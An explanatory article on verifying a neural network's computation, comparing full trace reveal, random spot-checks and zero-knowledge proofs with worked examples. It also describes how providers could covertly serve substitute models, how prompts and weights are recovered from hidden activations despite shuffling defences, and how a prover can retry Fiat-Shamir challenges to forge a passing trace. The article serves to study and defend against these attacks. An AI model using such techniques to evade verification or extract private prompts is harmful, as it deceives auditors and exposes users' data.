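# Verifying a neural network's computation without revealing its hidden activations: full reveal, random spot-checks and zero-knowledge proofs

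## What does it mean to verify a neural network's computation?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of multiplications and additions. The input may encode a photograph or a sentence, and the output may be a label for the photograph or a score for each possible next word. Most people who use a large network send an input to a company's servers and get an output back, and nothing in the output shows which network produced it. Verifying the computation means checking that a stated output came from running a stated network on a stated input. The party that ran the network and makes this claim is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. The check covers only whether the arithmetic was done correctly, and a network can give a wrong answer even when it was.

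### The forward pass and its trace

A network consists of neurons in layers, and one run from the input layer to the output layer is a forward pass. During the run each neuron outputs a single number, its activation. Neurons in the input layer simply output the input. Every later neuron takes the activations of the neurons that feed it, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training has fixed), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write this step as

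$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the simple function, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on neuron $j$'s input from neuron $i$. The sum runs over $G_j$, the set of all neurons that feed into neuron $j$, and the result $a_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output neuron, which applies no ReLU. The input is (1, 2). The first middle neuron has the weights (1, 2), the second has (3, −1), and the output neuron has (2, −1). The whole forward pass is three equations:

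- first hidden neuron: ReLU(1·1 + 2·2) = 5
- second hidden neuron: ReLU(3·1 − 1·2) = 1
- output: 2·5 − 1·1 = 9

The two middle activations, 5 and 1, are hidden, meaning that they lie between the input and the output and a user never sees them. The trace is the list of all activations in one run, here (1, 2, 5, 1, 9). A local check is the recomputation of one neuron, or one layer, from the activations and weights that feed into it.

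Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the output is 8 and gives the hidden activations as (5, 2). The output equation holds, since 2·5 − 1·2 = 8, and so does the equation for the first hidden neuron. The equation for the second fails, because that neuron's weights and the input produce 1, not 2. The prover could instead give the correct hidden activations, (5, 1), and still claim an output of 8, but then the output equation fails. If the input is right and every equation holds, then the first layer is right, hence the second, and so on up to the output. A false output therefore means that at least one local check in the trace fails, and the verifier has to find it.

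A real network has many values to check. For Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023 with about seven billion weights, Anchuri and colleagues work with a trace of 192 tables, each of 64 by 4,096 numbers, or roughly 50 million values for one run. Language models also contain steps more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same argument applies because each step is still a fixed function of earlier values.

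### The claim needs fixed weights

Proving that some network of this shape turns (1, 2) into 8 is useless, because someone can choose weights that make it true. For example, changing the output weights from (2, −1) to (2, −2) makes the same hidden activations give 10 − 2 = 8. Similarly, a company that secretly runs a cheaper model can do all the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong weights.

The claim has to tie the output to particular weights, even when the prover keeps them secret. The prover usually does this by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, in advance. The prover then claims that the output came from these committed weights on this input. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), Peng, Zhao and colleagues write this claim as the equation $f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$, where $x$ is the input,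 $\hat{y}$ the claimed output and $\theta$ the weights. The verifier sees $x$ and $\hat{y}$ but not $\theta$.

That division suits a customer, who supplied the input. An auditor examining how a bank's model treated its clients may have no right to see their data. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, therefore defines verification so that both the input and the weights are hidden. The verifier sees only the output, a proof and a commitment to the model's identity. Under either definition, someone must have computed the commitment from the right weights, which Anchuri and colleagues assume.

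### Who wants the check, and why the prover may resist

The typical verifier is a customer who worries about being served a cheaper model than the one they paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money on computing by billing for Llama-3.1-405B but serving the 70B version, or a copy with less precise weights. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for this among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models where the official channel is expensive or closed. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each offering one named model, at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to specially designed questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set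 of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these suggestive numbers cautiously. A drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause, a fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and results from three services are weak evidence about the other fourteen. Some of this uncertainty is present in any audit that sees only text. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that swaps the model on a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. Its test has to distinguish such a provider from an honest one that runs the model with different settings, and it tolerates a false-alarm rate of up to 10% on honest endpoints. A text-only audit can gather evidence against an endpoint from many answers, but it can't establish where one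 particular answer came from. For that, the verifier needs evidence about the computation itself.

Auditors worry that a provider will show them one model and serve the public another. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software made cars behave differently under test than on the road. Anchuri and colleagues give two examples involving AI models. A provider might certify a model trained to refuse harmful requests, then serve a variant without the refusals so that users complain less. Or it might certify a model trained only on licensed data, then serve a better one trained on material it had no right to use. In both cases, even an excellent audit of the certified weights protects nobody unless there is a way to check that those weights produced the answers users get.

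States may also want this assurance from each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats a government or a company as the prover and a government body or a third party as the verifier. One aim is to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the prover declared. For example, if a state promises others remote access to a particular model, the recipients need to know that the outputs come from that model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the prover in such a deal as a "covert adversary" who exploits any gap in the monitoring and complies only when detection is likely.

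The obvious way to check a neural network's computation is to give the verifier the weights and let them repeat the run. A customer usually lacks the hardware for that. An auditor or a state may well have it, but the company may not want to share what the verifier needs. Companies treat weights as valuable property and are reluctant to reveal the internal details of a run, as Peng and colleagues note, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives privacy and competition as the reasons. Secrecy matters even more between rival states. Baker and colleagues point out that past arms-control inspections were politically acceptable only if they didn't leak security secrets, and AI companies have weights, algorithms and user data that are worth stealing. Hidden activations are worth stealing too, because they carry information about both the weights and the input.

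### Commitments and openings

A commitment is a short value that the prover sends to fix its data in advance. The prover can later open the commitment by revealing some of the data, which the verifier checks against the short value. Anchuri and colleagues do this with a Merkle tree, a construction from the 1980s that uses a hash function. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and for a good one, nobody knows how to find two different inputs that produce the same string.

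In the example, the prover commits to four activations, the inputs 1 and 2 and the hidden values 5 and 1, and states the output, 9, openly. It hashes the four activations in that order to get $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$. It then hashes these in pairs, $h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4)$, and hashes the two results into the root, $H(h_{12}, h_{34})$, which is the commitment. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the root is 32 bytes long regardless of the number of activations. The false trace has 2 as its fourth activation, so its root is different.

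To open the third activation, the prover sends the number 5 together with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes 5 to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$, combines the result with $h_{12}$ and checks that the outcome matches the root. To show 6 after committing to 5, the prover would need two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find. The prover can't change the activation's position either, because the root depends on the order of the hashes. The number of accompanying hashes grows slowly with the size of the tree, from two for four values to 26 for 50 million.

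In *Self-Proving LLMs* (2026), their notes for an MIT course, Gozon and Tian require a commitment to be binding, so that the prover can't open it to two different values, and hiding, so that the verifier can't read the value before the prover opens it. The tree above is binding but doesn't hide the activations well. Its first and fourth activations are both 1, so $h_1$ and $h_4$ are identical, which reveals that the two activations are equal. The verifier can also hash small numbers until one matches. To prevent this, the prover can hash each activation together with a fresh random string, which it discloses only when it opens that activation.

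The prover must commit to its data before the verifier issues a challenge, which is a random question about that data. A prover who knew the question beforehand could put the one equation that doesn't hold where the verifier wouldn't check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system in which the provider stores hashes of the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client later selects a block and recomputes it.

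### Completeness, soundness error and zero knowledge

Three properties describe how good a check is. Completeness means the verifier accepts an honest prover. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

Gozon and Tian work through a puzzle that has all three. It consists of points, some of them joined by lines. The prover claims to have coloured the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and it must keep the colouring secret. It shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of every point and sends the commitments. The verifier picks a line at random, the prover opens the commitments for the points at its two ends, and the verifier accepts if the colours differ.

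An honest prover always passes, so completeness is perfect. The soundness error can be worked out for four points joined in pairs by six lines. With only three colours, any colouring gives the same colour to both ends of at least one line. The verifier checks one line at random and finds such a line with probability at least 1/6, so one round has a soundness error of 5/6. That is high, but more independent rounds reduce it.

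The puzzle's proof is zero-knowledge because, after the shuffle, the verifier sees only two different random colours in each round, which it could have written down without the prover's help. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, a program that doesn't know the secret but still produces records that the verifier can't tell from real ones. In the puzzle, the simulator guesses a line, gives its two ends different random colours, fills in the rest arbitrarily and starts again whenever the verifier picks another line. If such a program exists, the verifier can't have learned anything from the real conversation. Activations can't be shuffled this way. The 5 in the example has to stay 5 for the equations to hold, so opening it reveals the actual value.

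How small the soundness error must be depends on the prover. Anchuri and colleagues argue that a modest chance of detection per request may deter a company that faces a heavy penalty, or that would have to cheat on thousands of requests to gain anything. Their weaker guarantee covers only a prover who runs a different network and submits that network's real trace, while their stronger one, full soundness, also covers a prover who invents a trace. Both guarantees count a claim as false only when its output is further than a chosen distance from the correct one, so in the example a verifier who tolerated an error of 1 would not count the 8 as false.

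There are three main ways to check the claim. In a full reveal, the prover shows the whole trace and the verifier runs every local check. In a spot-check, the prover fixes its values and then answers challenges that test either a random weighted sum of all the values or a random part of the trace. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover sends cryptographic evidence that the committed weights turn this input into this output, and the verifier checks that evidence without seeing any weights or hidden activations.

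## What does checking every revealed activation prove, and what does it give away?

A full reveal of the small example network takes three local checks. On the false trace (1, 2, 5, 2, 8), only the check of the second hidden neuron fails. The output check passes because it uses the prover's false 2 rather than the correct 1. Each local check tests only whether one value follows from others the prover supplied, so a dishonest prover can change one activation, compute everything after it correctly, and fail only one check. In a trace of 50 million values, every check but one may pass, and a verifier who opens only a random part of the trace will probably miss the one that fails.

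### Why passing every check proves the output

Suppose the verifier knows the right input and the right weights, and all the arithmetic is exact. Write $a^{(l)}$ for the correct activations of layer $l$, $\tilde a^{(l)}$ for the ones in the prover's trace, and $W^{(l)}$ for the weights between layer $l-1$ and layer $l$. Passing every check means that, for every layer after the input,

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = \phi\big(W^{(l)}\,\tilde a^{(l-1)}\big)$$

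The verifier compares layer 0 with the input, so $\tilde a^{(0)} = a^{(0)}$. Layer 1 of the trace is then what the real network computes, and so is each later layer in turn, up to the output. This holds with certainty, whatever the prover's computing power, so the soundness error is zero. Completeness is perfect because an honest prover always passes.

The verifier has to know the input. The trace (1, 1, 3, 2, 4) passes all three checks, but it comes from running the network on (1, 1), so it proves nothing about the run on (1, 2). Exact arithmetic matters too, because without it honest runs on different hardware round differently, and the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches.

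Passing every check proves that the output is correct, but a failed check proves only that the trace is false. For example, the trace (1, 2, 6, 3, 9) fails at both hidden neurons, yet its output is correct, since 2·6 − 3 = 9. When a check fails, the verifier has to compute the output itself to learn whether it is wrong.

### Why not simply rerun the network?

A verifier who has the weights and the input could ignore the trace and run the network instead. Checking the trace saves no arithmetic, since running the example and checking it each take six multiplications. If the verifier has a suitable machine and wants to know only whether the output is right, a rerun is just as conclusive.

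The trace also lets the verifier check all layers at once, or give them to different machines, because it includes a claimed input for every layer. In a rerun, each layer has to wait for the one before it. Checking the trace can also locate a fault. A rerun of the example gives 9 instead of 8 but doesn't show where the error is, while the local checks identify the second hidden neuron. One isolated failure suggests a hardware fault or a deliberate edit. If the prover submitted the real trace of a different model, checks would fail wherever the weights differ enough to change the result.

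A verifier can also save time on language models by processing the whole reply at once. The model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the network because it depends on the tokens before it. The verifier already has the finished reply, so it can feed in the prompt and reply together and compute the activations at all positions in a single pass. This works because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. A graphics processor handles one large batch much faster than a long series of small steps, in which it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. This shortcut needs only the text of the reply, but it combines well with a revealed trace.

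*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines them. It runs a language model on many independently owned computers that users have no reason to trust. The system divides the model into segments of consecutive layers, and for each segment a publicly checkable lottery picks one computer to run it and several others to verify it. The computer that runs a segment commits to its activations for every token with a Merkle root, and a coordinator stores the activations. Each verifier then receives the activations that entered its segment, recomputes the segment in one pass and compares the results, with some tolerance for rounding. This applies the layer-by-layer argument to segments instead of single layers. With $L$ segments of equal size, the verifiers work in parallel and finish in roughly $1/L$ of the time a full pass takes.

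Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, but their measurements only loosely support that figure. They tested a model with seven billion parameters on a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply. They report an average overhead of 0.78%, but their breakdown lists 33 milliseconds for the verifier's pass and 1,278 for inference, which is about 2.6%. They also give a formula for the ratio, prompt length divided by the combined length of prompt and reply, which would come to 80% in this test. A few percent per verifier is a safer estimate, and each segment has several verifiers.

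The single pass also lets a provider cheat by generating the reply with a small model and then running the large model once over the prompt and reply. The resulting hidden activations are the large model's own for this text, so they pass every check on the hidden layers. The fraud is detectable only in the step from the last layer to the words, because the large model would have chosen different words. VeriLLM's verifier for the last segment therefore recomputes the choice of token. The protocol specifies this check for the final token, but the security analysis relies on checks at several positions. A full reveal needs the check at every position, since a small model and a large one often choose the same word. If the model samples tokens at random, the verifier also has to repeat the draw with the same seed.

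The user of such a system doesn't check the computation and has to trust the verifiers. Most runs are honest, so a lazy verifier could approve everything and usually be right. To prevent this, VeriLLM makes verifiers commit to their own recomputed activations and then open a few at random. Verifiers whose numbers don't match lose a deposit. A majority vote decides the verdict, with one appeal to a larger group. The user therefore relies on most of the network's verifiers being honest. The exact argument for a full reveal doesn't need this assumption.

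### Settling a dispute between two provers

A verifier who can't run even one segment may still be able to ask two provers for the same output. If the outputs match, the verifier accepts. If they differ, the verifier acts as a referee and can find a liar by recomputing a single step, because two runs with the same input but different outputs must diverge somewhere. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces this method, called refereed delegation, to 2013 work by Canetti and colleagues.

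In the example, one prover has the trace (1, 2, 5, 1, 9) and the other has (1, 2, 5, 2, 8). They agree at position 1 and disagree at position 5. The referee asks both for position 3, and both answer 5, so their first disagreement comes later. At position 4 one answers 1 and the other answers 2, so this is their first disagreement. The referee computes position 4 by applying the weights (3, −1) to the inputs 1 and 2, on which both provers agree. The result is 1, so the referee rejects the prover who answered 2.

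Each question halves the part of the trace where the first disagreement could be, which is why the method is called bisection. A trace of $n$ values takes about $\log_2 n$ questions, or 26 for 50 million values.

Comparing bare activations isn't quite enough. Two traces might disagree at an early position and happen to agree in the middle, and the referee would then search the wrong half. Anchuri and colleagues avoid this by having each prover commit to a list of pairs,

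$$A_k = \big[\,a_k,\; H(a_0, \ldots, a_{k-1})\,\big]$$

so that every activation comes with a hash of all the activations before it. If the provers' pairs match at position $k$, their traces match everywhere up to $k$, unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash. When the search ends, the provers agree on everything that feeds the disputed neuron, and so at most one of their values for it can be right. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the correct claim always wins if at least one of the two provers is honest. The referee doesn't need the whole model either. The provers open only the disputed neuron's weights, from a commitment that someone made honestly beforehand.

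Verde applies the idea in coarser steps. Its provers narrow the dispute to one step of training or inference and then to one operator, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee recomputes with about a hundredth of the resources the whole model needs. Verde skips the halving because, with fewer than a hundred checkpoints to compare, sending all the hashes at once is quicker. Honest provers must agree to the last bit, so Verde includes a software library that makes different processors add numbers in the same order. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the library adds about 60% to the running time. Including the work duplicated by running two provers, Verde puts the total overhead at less than tenfold.

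Verde guarantees a correct output only if at least one prover is honest. If all the provers lie and give different outputs, Verde exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false output. If they all give the same false output, Verde accepts it because there is no dispute to settle. The provers also need the complete weights. These are already available for an openly published model, but a company with a secret model would have to share its weights with an independent party. The company could run both provers itself, but then nothing would ensure that either is honest.

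### Recovering the weights

A verifier needs the weights to run every local check. A company can't keep them secret by showing outsiders only the activations and leaving the checks to someone it trusts, because enough activations determine the weights.

Two traces are enough to recover all the first-layer weights in the example. Call the first hidden neuron's unknown weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In the run on (1, 2), it outputs 5, so $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, which many pairs of weights satisfy. In a second run, on (1, 0), it outputs 1, so $w_1 = 1$ and therefore $w_2 = 2$. The second hidden neuron outputs 1 and 3 in the same two runs, so its weights are 3 and −1.

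The general case is the same calculation with larger matrices. For a linear layer with $d$ inputs, put $d$ input vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the corresponding outputs as the columns of $Y$. The layer computes $WX = Y$. If the input vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then $X$ has an inverse and

$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

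For the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

ReLU slows this down a little. When a neuron outputs 0, an observer learns only that the sum wasn't positive, so they need $d$ independent input-output pairs in which that neuron's output is positive. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the width of Llama-2-7B, that means 4,096 pairs. Each token position supplies one pair, so 64 runs of 64 tokens could be enough. Rounding makes the recovered weights approximate.

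Opening fewer values reduces the information leaked per run but doesn't eliminate it. Anchuri and colleagues note that their protocol, which opens only a small part of the trace, isn't zero-knowledge and reveals information about the model.

### Recovering the prompt

Hidden activations also reveal the input. In the example, someone who knows the weights and sees the hidden activations 5 and 1 can solve $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ and $3x_1 - x_2 = 1$ to get the input (1, 2). This is harmless when customers check their own requests, because they already know the input. It matters when the verifier has no right to see the input, like the auditor of a bank's model, or when strangers' computers run parts of the model. For the second situation, *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes ways to reconstruct prompts from the intermediate results that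 computers pass to each other, including one for an attacker who can send only a few queries and has no other data.

For a language model, the attacker can use trial and error instead of algebra. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran et al., 2025) presents such an attack on models with public weights. The attacker has the hidden state, or list of activations, at each token position in one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs tokens from the vocabulary through the model until one reproduces that state. The attacker then finds the second token in the same way, and so on. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prompt of $N$ tokens, this takes at most $V \cdot N$ trials instead of $V^N$. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes at most about 6.4 million trials.

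In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the same group used a language model to choose which tokens to try first. This cut the number of trials to about 100 per token and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes. They accepted near matches because the attacker's hardware may round differently. On 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, the attack recovered every prompt exactly from each of six layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, and 99.7% to 100% of them from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the layer. The rare errors came mostly from odd formatting or accidentally repeated words, where the attack accepted a likely but wrong token too early.

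This works only if different prompts produce different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost always do. Their theorem covers transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position draws only on earlier text. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

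where $r$ is the final hidden state at the last token and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$. If every part of the model is a sufficiently smooth function, $h$ is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set so thin that it has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights then land in the thin set with probability zero, and they show that training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

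The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth functions, and ReLU isn't smooth. In the example network, the inputs (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) both give the hidden activations (0, 0), so nobody could tell from the activations which input was used. Coarsely rounding the weights or giving two tokens identical representations can also create such collisions. The practical evidence therefore matters more than the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared every pair of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, on six models and found no collisions. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts whose states were closest together, and found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion pairs per model.

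Their own recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the same token-by-token search but chooses candidates using gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the hidden state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four-bit weights. These prompts are short, but Thomas and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery in small tests with more than 200 tokens.

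Both attacks need the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient way to recover the prompt from it, which they leave to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the states at all positions and describes efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Outputs leak prompts too, but less reliably. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used only the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In their most striking case, they raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

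In a full reveal, the verifier has everything the stronger attacks need, as does anyone who obtains a stored trace of a model with public weights. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should fall under the same data-protection rules as prompts. On that view, a provider that stores traces for a later audit is storing its users' text.

### Defences against recovery

One proposed defence is to shuffle the activations before showing them. Thomas and colleagues examined three private inference schemes that do this, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. An attacker can defeat the shuffle without trying every possible order, which the schemes' designers argue nobody could do. The attacker sorts the numbers in the observed state and in each candidate state before comparing them, so their original order doesn't matter. If the positions are shuffled too, the attacker compares each candidate with all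 the positions not yet matched. Against both kinds of shuffle together, the attack recovered at least 99.0% of prompts from Gemma and 97.6% from Llama. Shuffling protects the secret in the three-colour puzzle because the colours are interchangeable, but a hidden state's set of numbers identifies the text even out of order.

*Hidden No More* reports that the attack also works against various defences that add random noise. Noise would interfere with verification too, because honest activations would no longer satisfy the local checks exactly.

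Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, a system that divides the token positions among several computers so that none of them sees the whole sequence of hidden states. They report that it withstands their attack and earlier ones. Cascade is meant for running a model privately, and a single verifier can't easily adopt it because transformers combine information from different positions. A verifier who holds only some of the positions can't recompute those steps.

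*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes Talaria, which performs the operations on a client's data inside a confidential virtual machine, a part of a server that the hardware shields from the server's operator. The output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. However, hiding the activations from the operator in this way also prevents an outside verifier from checking them.

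## How do K random challenges cut the chance of missing an error to 2^-K?

In a full reveal, the verifier repeats all of the prover's arithmetic. A random-combination check can take far less work. The verifier adds up a layer's claimed values with random weights and tests only whether the total is right. If each weight is 0 or 1, a single wrong value changes half of all possible totals, however large the layer is, so a few dozen random tests will almost certainly detect the error.

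### Freivalds' check

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for testing a claim that two matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. The verifier picks a random column vector $v$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. If $AB = C$, the two sides agree for every $v$, so an honest prover always passes. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* notes give a short proof that a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2.

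Let $D = C - AB$ be the error. Since $C$ is wrong, some entry $d_{ij}$ of $D$ isn't zero. Row $i$ of $Dv$ is

$$(Dv)_i = d_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}\,v_k$$

Suppose the verifier has already drawn every bit of $v$ except $v_j$. The sum on the right is then a fixed number $f$. The whole expression equals $f$ if $v_j = 0$ and $f + d_{ij}$ if $v_j = 1$. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero, and the coin flip for $v_j$ exposes the error with probability at least 1/2.

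The first layer of the example network multiplies the weights $W$, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), by the input $x = (1, 2)$. Both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The correct result is $z = (5, 1)$, but the dishonest prover claims (5, 2), an error of (0, 1). Here the verifier multiplies from the left and compares $v^\top W x$ with $v^\top z$. There are four possible challenges:

| Challenge $v$ | Correct total | Claimed total | Result |
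|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | error missed |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | error missed |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | error found |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 7 | error found |

The verifier misses the error exactly when the second bit is 0. With $K$ independent vectors, it misses the error only if the second bit is 0 every time, which has probability $2^{-K}$. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten vectors and less than one in a trillion for forty.

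The prover can't raise its chance of escaping detection above one half by choosing a different error. An error of (1, −1) cancels for the challenges (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it goes undetected half the time. An error of (1, 1) cancels only for (0, 0), so it goes undetected a quarter of the time. Against a sampled check, which examines only a few values, the prover can improve its chances by choosing a different error.

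### One large challenge instead of K small ones

A random bit gives an error probability of 1/2 because it has only two possible values. Drawing the entries of $v$ from a larger set makes this probability smaller. This works most neatly in a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, where the result of every operation is replaced by its remainder on division by $p$. Modulo 101, for example, 93 + 43 = 136 becomes 35.

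Every nonzero number in the field has an inverse, so the equation $f + d_{ij} v_j = 0$ has exactly one solution among the $p$ possible values of $v_j$. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most $1/p$, according to notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525* course.

Suppose the verifier draws $v = (7, 20)$ modulo 101. Multiplying the rows of $W$ by these numbers and adding them gives (67, −6), which is (67, 95) modulo 101. Multiplying by the input (1, 2) gives 67 + 190 = 257, which is 55 modulo 101. The correct activations also give 7·5 + 20·1 = 55, while the false ones give 7·5 + 20·2 = 75. The false claim passes only if the second entry of $v$ is 0, which has probability 1/101. This is smaller than the chance of missing the error after six coin-flip rounds (1/64) but larger than after seven (1/128).

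One challenge with random numbers modulo a prime $p$ near $2^K$ catches errors about as reliably as $K$ rounds with random bits. Both use $nK$ random bits to check $n$ values, since the single challenge needs a $K$-bit number for each value, but the verifier goes through the data once instead of $K$ times. If $p$ is too small, the verifier can repeat the check $k$ times to cut the chance of missing an error to $1/p^k$.

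Slides from Georgetown University describe a variant with a much shorter challenge. The verifier picks one random number $\alpha$ and uses its powers $\alpha, \alpha^2, \ldots, \alpha^n$ as the entries of $v$. The total error is then a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$. A nonzero polynomial of this degree is zero for at most $n$ values of $\alpha$, so the soundness error is at most $n/p$. In the example, the error (1, −1) gives $\alpha - \alpha^2$, which is zero for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, so it goes undetected with probability 2/101. For a layer of 4,096 values and a prime near $2^{31}$, the bound rises from $2^{-31}$ to $2^{-19}$, but the verifier sends only one number instead of 4,096.

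Working modulo $p$ creates one new way to cheat. Modulo 101, 1 and 102 are the same, so a prover who claims the second activation is 102 instead of 1 passes every challenge. To prevent this, the verifier must choose $p$ larger than the range of values an honest run can produce and reject any claimed value outside that range.

### When the check saves work

Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' check takes about $3n^2$, because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times.

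The check saves no computation when a network layer processes a single input, because the layer is already a matrix-vector product. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that computing $v^\top W$ takes as much computation as computing $Wx$. In the example, the direct computation takes four multiplications and the check takes eight.

The check saves work on a batch of inputs, such as the tokens of a finished reply from a language model, because the verifier computes $v^\top W$ once and uses it for all of them. For 64 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, recomputing the layer takes 64 · 4,096², or about 1.07 billion, multiplications. The check takes 16.8 million for $v^\top W$ and another 8,192 per token, for a total of 17.3 million, about 62 times fewer.

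### What the bound requires

The prover must commit to its claim before it learns the challenge. If it knows the challenge will be (1, 1), it can claim the activations (4, 2) instead of the correct (5, 1) and pass the check, because both pairs add up to 6.

The challenges must also be fresh and unpredictable. Using the same vector $K$ times is no better than using it once. If the verifier keeps one secret vector for many claims, its verdicts gradually reveal that vector. Modulo 101, every nonzero vector with two entries is a multiple of one of 102 vectors. A prover who can keep submitting false claims and seeing the verdicts can therefore find an error that cancels within 102 attempts, then reuse it for as long as the verifier keeps the same vector. The verifier can prevent this by drawing a new vector after every rejection.

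The bound $2^{-K}$ holds even if the rounds aren't independent, as long as a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses similar reasoning for a person who questions a language model and chooses each question based on earlier answers. It proves that the person's chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, provided that each round has a known bound on how often a false claim passes.

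### The Fiat-Shamir transform and offline retries

The Fiat-Shamir transform lets a prover publish a single proof that anyone can check later, without a verifier present to issue challenges. It replaces the verifier's random challenge with a hash of the prover's own messages. The prover can't choose the hash's value, and any reader can recompute it. The hash must cover the whole claim, because the prover could otherwise change the missing part after seeing the challenge. Some real systems have left part of the claim out of the hash.

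Even with a correct hash, a cheating prover can retry in private, whereas a live verifier would catch its first failed attempt. The prover commits to a false trace and computes the challenge. If the challenge exposes the error, the prover changes one of the random strings in the commitment to get a new hash and therefore a new challenge. Each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-K}$, so the prover needs about $2^K$ attempts on average.

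Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, attacked their own system this way, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their prover commits to the activations between consecutive chunks of the network, and a hash of these commitments determines which chunks it has to prove. They forged the activations at one boundary and recommitted to them until the hash picked neither of the two adjacent chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and the average number of attempts matched the predicted value, which is one divided by the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

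The system checks only a few chunks, so evading detection was easy. At the same speed, an attack would take about 3.6 hours against a check with $K = 20$ and about 435 years with $K = 40$, though splitting the search across many machines would shorten both times. A soundness error of one in a million, which is small when each failed attempt has consequences, is far too large when an attacker can retry without any.

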